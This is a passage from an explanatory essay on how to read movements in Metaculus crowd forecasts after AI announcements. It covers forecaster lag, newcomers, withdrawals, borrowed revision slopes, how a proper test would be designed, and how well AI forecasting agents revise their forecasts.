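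A reader who knew that 20 of the 100 had returned could correct for the lag. Those 20 hold 69% of the weight and the display has risen 5.5 points, so the full revision should be 5.5/0.69, or 8 points. This assumes that the other 80 would make the same revision if they returned. But they may have seen the announcement, decided that it changed nothing and not bothered to reaffirm their old forecasts. In that case the median of all 100 people's beliefs is 21.6%, and the display will tend to fall from 25.5% as the others reaffirm. The same first week can therefore lead to a false drift or a false reversal, depending on why the others stayed away.

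A platform could give most weight to forecasts made since the crowd's opinion last appeared to shift. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, MacKay and Powell, 2025) does this by estimating the probability that the distribution of forecasts shifted at each point in the past. On 650 Metaculus questions, the resulting median had an average squared error of 0.137, against 0.143 for a median that weighted all forecasts equally. A median that discounted old forecasts at a steady rate did worse than both, at 0.151, so responding faster to new forecasts doesn't always make the median more accurate.

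### Newcomers, leavers and changed rules

An announcement also attracts new forecasters. Suppose none of the 100 original forecasters changes their mind, but 20 newcomers arrive with forecasts spread evenly between 18% and 38%. The display rises to 25.2%, almost the same as when 20 existing forecasters raised theirs by eight points. The announcement may only have prompted the newcomers to record opinions they had held for years. If the original 100 then reaffirm their forecasts, the newcomers' forecasts become the oldest and the display returns to about 20%.

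Withdrawals can also move a crowd forecast. Metaculus's explanation of withdrawals uses an imaginary question with three forecasters, where the crowd forecast is a simple median. On the first day Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins the next day with 20%, which lowers it to 60%. Bailey then withdraws, and it drops to 50%. The crowd forecast has fallen by 20 points although nobody has revised their own.

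A forecast may move because the question has changed. Metaculus's administrators sometimes clarify the criteria of an open question, usually soon after it opens or when the wording is inconsistent. The source used to settle the question may also change its method. Metaculus adopts the new figures if it considers the change minor. If the change is substantial, it generally uses the old method or a similar source, and it cancels the question if neither is available. For example, a forecast of FrontierMath scores could reasonably have moved in June 2026, when Epoch corrected the benchmark's faulty problems, even if no AI system had improved.

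### What two borrowed slopes imply

Suppose these explanations don't apply and the crowd really has moved from 20% to 28%. An error-on-revision slope would give a corrected forecast:

corrected forecast = new forecast + slope × (new forecast − old forecast)

The slope for economists' consensus forecasts of inflation was about +1.2. Using it here gives 28 + 1.2 × 8, or about 38%. A slope of −0.2, typical of individual economists' forecasts of several variables, gives 28 − 0.2 × 8, or about 26%.

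Neither slope comes from AI questions. The negative slope describes individual forecasters, whereas the platform displays a crowd's forecast. Even consensus slopes varied across economic series, from −0.43 to +1.41. The formula also has no upper limit, which works for inflation but not for a probability. After a move from 50% to 80%, a slope of +1.2 would imply a probability of 116%.

Nobody appears to have published an error-on-revision slope for AI questions. The nearest thing is the belief-movement test in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. Over the second half of each question's life, the displayed forecasts on 199 AI questions had an average movement of 0.0219 and an average uncertainty reduction of 0.0144. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 52%, compared with 25% across all 5,335 questions. Taken at face value, this excess suggests overreaction or noise.

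The analysis found that the excess was not statistically significant, but it tested each question separately and averaged the results, which could easily miss a small tendency common to many questions. More seriously, it included questions about quantities and dates, for which p(1 − p) does not measure uncertainty. The displayed forecast also combines real revisions with the effects of lag and of new forecasters joining. The 52% is therefore a reason to run a better test, but not to discount a particular rise.

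Without evidence that the latest forecast, 28%, is too high or too low, it is the best one to use. A reader who adjusts it to 38% or 26% is assuming that AI forecasters behave like a particular group of economists.

### What a reader can check

The chance that an event happens by a fixed date is easier to interpret than a median date, which moves later as time passes without the event. On a Metaculus date question, switching the chart to cumulative probability shows the crowd's estimate of that chance for any date. The reader should record that estimate for the same date before and after the announcement.

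A crowd forecast can move because different people are forecasting, so it helps to know how many people are in both readings. If a question had 100 forecasters and 190 forecasts before the announcement, and has 120 forecasters and 210 forecasts a week later, all 20 new forecasts came from newcomers. If it has 210 forecasts but still 100 forecasters, the new ones came from people who had already forecast. A panel that asks the same people twice, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, avoids most of this problem, as does a forecaster who publishes dated probabilities under their own name.

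Related questions can show how far the crowd expected its forecast to move on a piece of news. In Metaculus's conditional pairs, forecasters estimate the probability of one event both if another happens and if it doesn't. Suppose the crowd had put the chance of the 2030 milestone at 35% if some system passed a certain test this year and at 10% if none did, and had put the chance of a pass at 40%. Its overall forecast should have been 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10%, or 20%. If a system then passes, the forecast should rise to 35%. A rise to 28% is eight of the fifteen points implied by the crowd's earlier forecasts.

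This check needs no outside estimate of how strong the news was. It can still mislead if few people answered the conditional questions, or if the system passed by a wider margin than anyone had in mind. Forecasts of mutually exclusive outcomes are easier to compare. Metaculus does not force their probabilities to add up to 100%, so a total that moves well away from 100% after an announcement suggests that people have updated some outcomes but not others.

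The correct size of the move depends mostly on how diagnostic the announcement was. A rise from 20% to 28% is correct if the announcement was about 1.56 times as likely in a world where the milestone happens by 2030 as in one where it doesn't. An impressive demonstration that the company would have staged either way should hardly change the forecast. The same is true of a result that was public weeks earlier, or one that only continues a known trend.

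Laboratory results don't replace this judgment. After the crowd's rise to 28%, the right figure would be about 27% if the crowd misjudged signals the way participants did in the card experiment, and about 47% if it misjudged them the way the basketball fans did.

### What a proper test would need

A researcher would first have to choose the announcements without looking at the forecasts. If they picked announcements because forecasts jumped afterward, they would select cases in which noise had enlarged the jump, and those jumps would tend to reverse. Writing down a rule in advance, such as "every new record on this index by one of these five companies", avoids that. The list should also include disappointing releases, which help distinguish underreaction from constant pessimism. Software that finds shifts in the forecasts, such as the *Kairosis* method, would be a poor way to choose events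 because it would miss announcements the crowd ignored, though Hassoun and colleagues suggest using such shifts to study whether a crowd responds too much or too little.

The questions should have yes-or-no answers and fixed deadlines, and they should be open before the announcement and for at least three months after it. The researcher would record individual forecasts and follow people who answered both before and after the announcement. For each announcement, the test would compare the change over the first day with the further change by the end of a month and by the end of a quarter. Using a single window could miss a drift during the first month that reverses by the end of the quarter, which is roughly what Angeletos and colleagues found in economic forecasts.

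Random errors in the first-day forecasts would look like overreaction. To avoid this, the researcher could split the forecasters at random and measure the first change in one half and the later change in the other.

The biggest obstacle is the small number of independent announcements. Suppose first-day changes are typically four points, and unrelated news typically moves the same probability by ten points over the following quarter. The standard error of the slope would be about (10/4)/√n, where n is the number of announcements. If the quarters can't overlap, only four announcements a year can be used. Distinguishing a slope of +1.2 from one of −0.2 would take about 13 announcements, or a little over three years. Distinguishing a slope of +0.5 from zero would take 100, or 25 years. Using forty AI questions instead of one would not help much, because they would all respond to the same announcement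 and the same later news.

Shorter windows contain less unrelated news. With one-month windows, the same arithmetic gives about 33 announcements for a slope of +0.5, or just under three years if one occurs every month. But a month may be too short for forecasters to correct an error, and may still include much of the lag from people returning late. Once the questions resolve, the researcher could also run the standard regression of errors on revisions, though 2030 milestones would require a long wait.

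### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasters are now AI agents, programs that search for information and produce a probability without a person guiding each step. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, an agent from the company Preseen came third. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, reports that agents held five of the top ten places partway through the summer tournament. Luck matters in such short contests. Preseen's agent had fallen to about 40th in the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

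Early evidence suggested that language models revise too little. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) paired Metaculus questions with news articles to make 1,613 cases. It collected probabilities from six small open models before and after they saw the news, and compared each change with the change in Metaculus's crowd forecast. The models' revisions were much smaller than the crowd's. When the larger reasoning models were also given all the earlier news, their revisions matched the crowd's less closely.

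Yuan and colleagues also concluded that the models often got the direction right, but their evidence is weak. When they compared probabilities, the best model matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) 35% of the time, about the same as random guessing among three answers. When they asked the models directly which way the news pointed, the best result was 49%. In the main test the models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of three percentage points even if they recognized that it was right. The crowd's displayed forecast is also an imperfect standard, because it lags and may have been responding to different news. These models were far weaker than the agents now competing with people.

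Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, found different mistakes in newer agents. In 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions, agents sometimes overstated evidence and changed probabilities without enough support. Attempts with these errors predicted the outcome about as often as attempts without them, so a correct prediction did not show that the agent had good reasons for its revisions.

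To fix this, they had the agent periodically write down its current probability, its evidence and what it still needed to find out, then clear everything else from its working memory. They also trained a model with rewards for well-supported revisions, whether or not the prediction came true. On 126 Polymarket questions, that model had an average squared error of 0.147, against 0.205 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a standard set-up and 0.134 for the human benchmark. Forecasts generally improved between an agent's first written summary and its last, but that does not show whether the revisions were the right size. The revisions also took place within a single research session, not over the weeks after an announcement.

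Metaculus leaves bots out of its displayed forecast by default, but agents can still influence it because leading human forecasters use AI for research. On prediction markets, agents can trade directly. Agents could shorten the lag because they can revisit a question every day at little cost. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources.

Agents may also make the remaining errors more alike. The economists' consensus underreacted partly because each economist had private information. Agents built on a few underlying models and reading the same websites would have much less of it, so averaging their forecasts would slow the crowd's reaction to news only slightly. But if they all overstated the importance of a demonstration, averaging would not remove the error, and the crowd forecast would overreact too.
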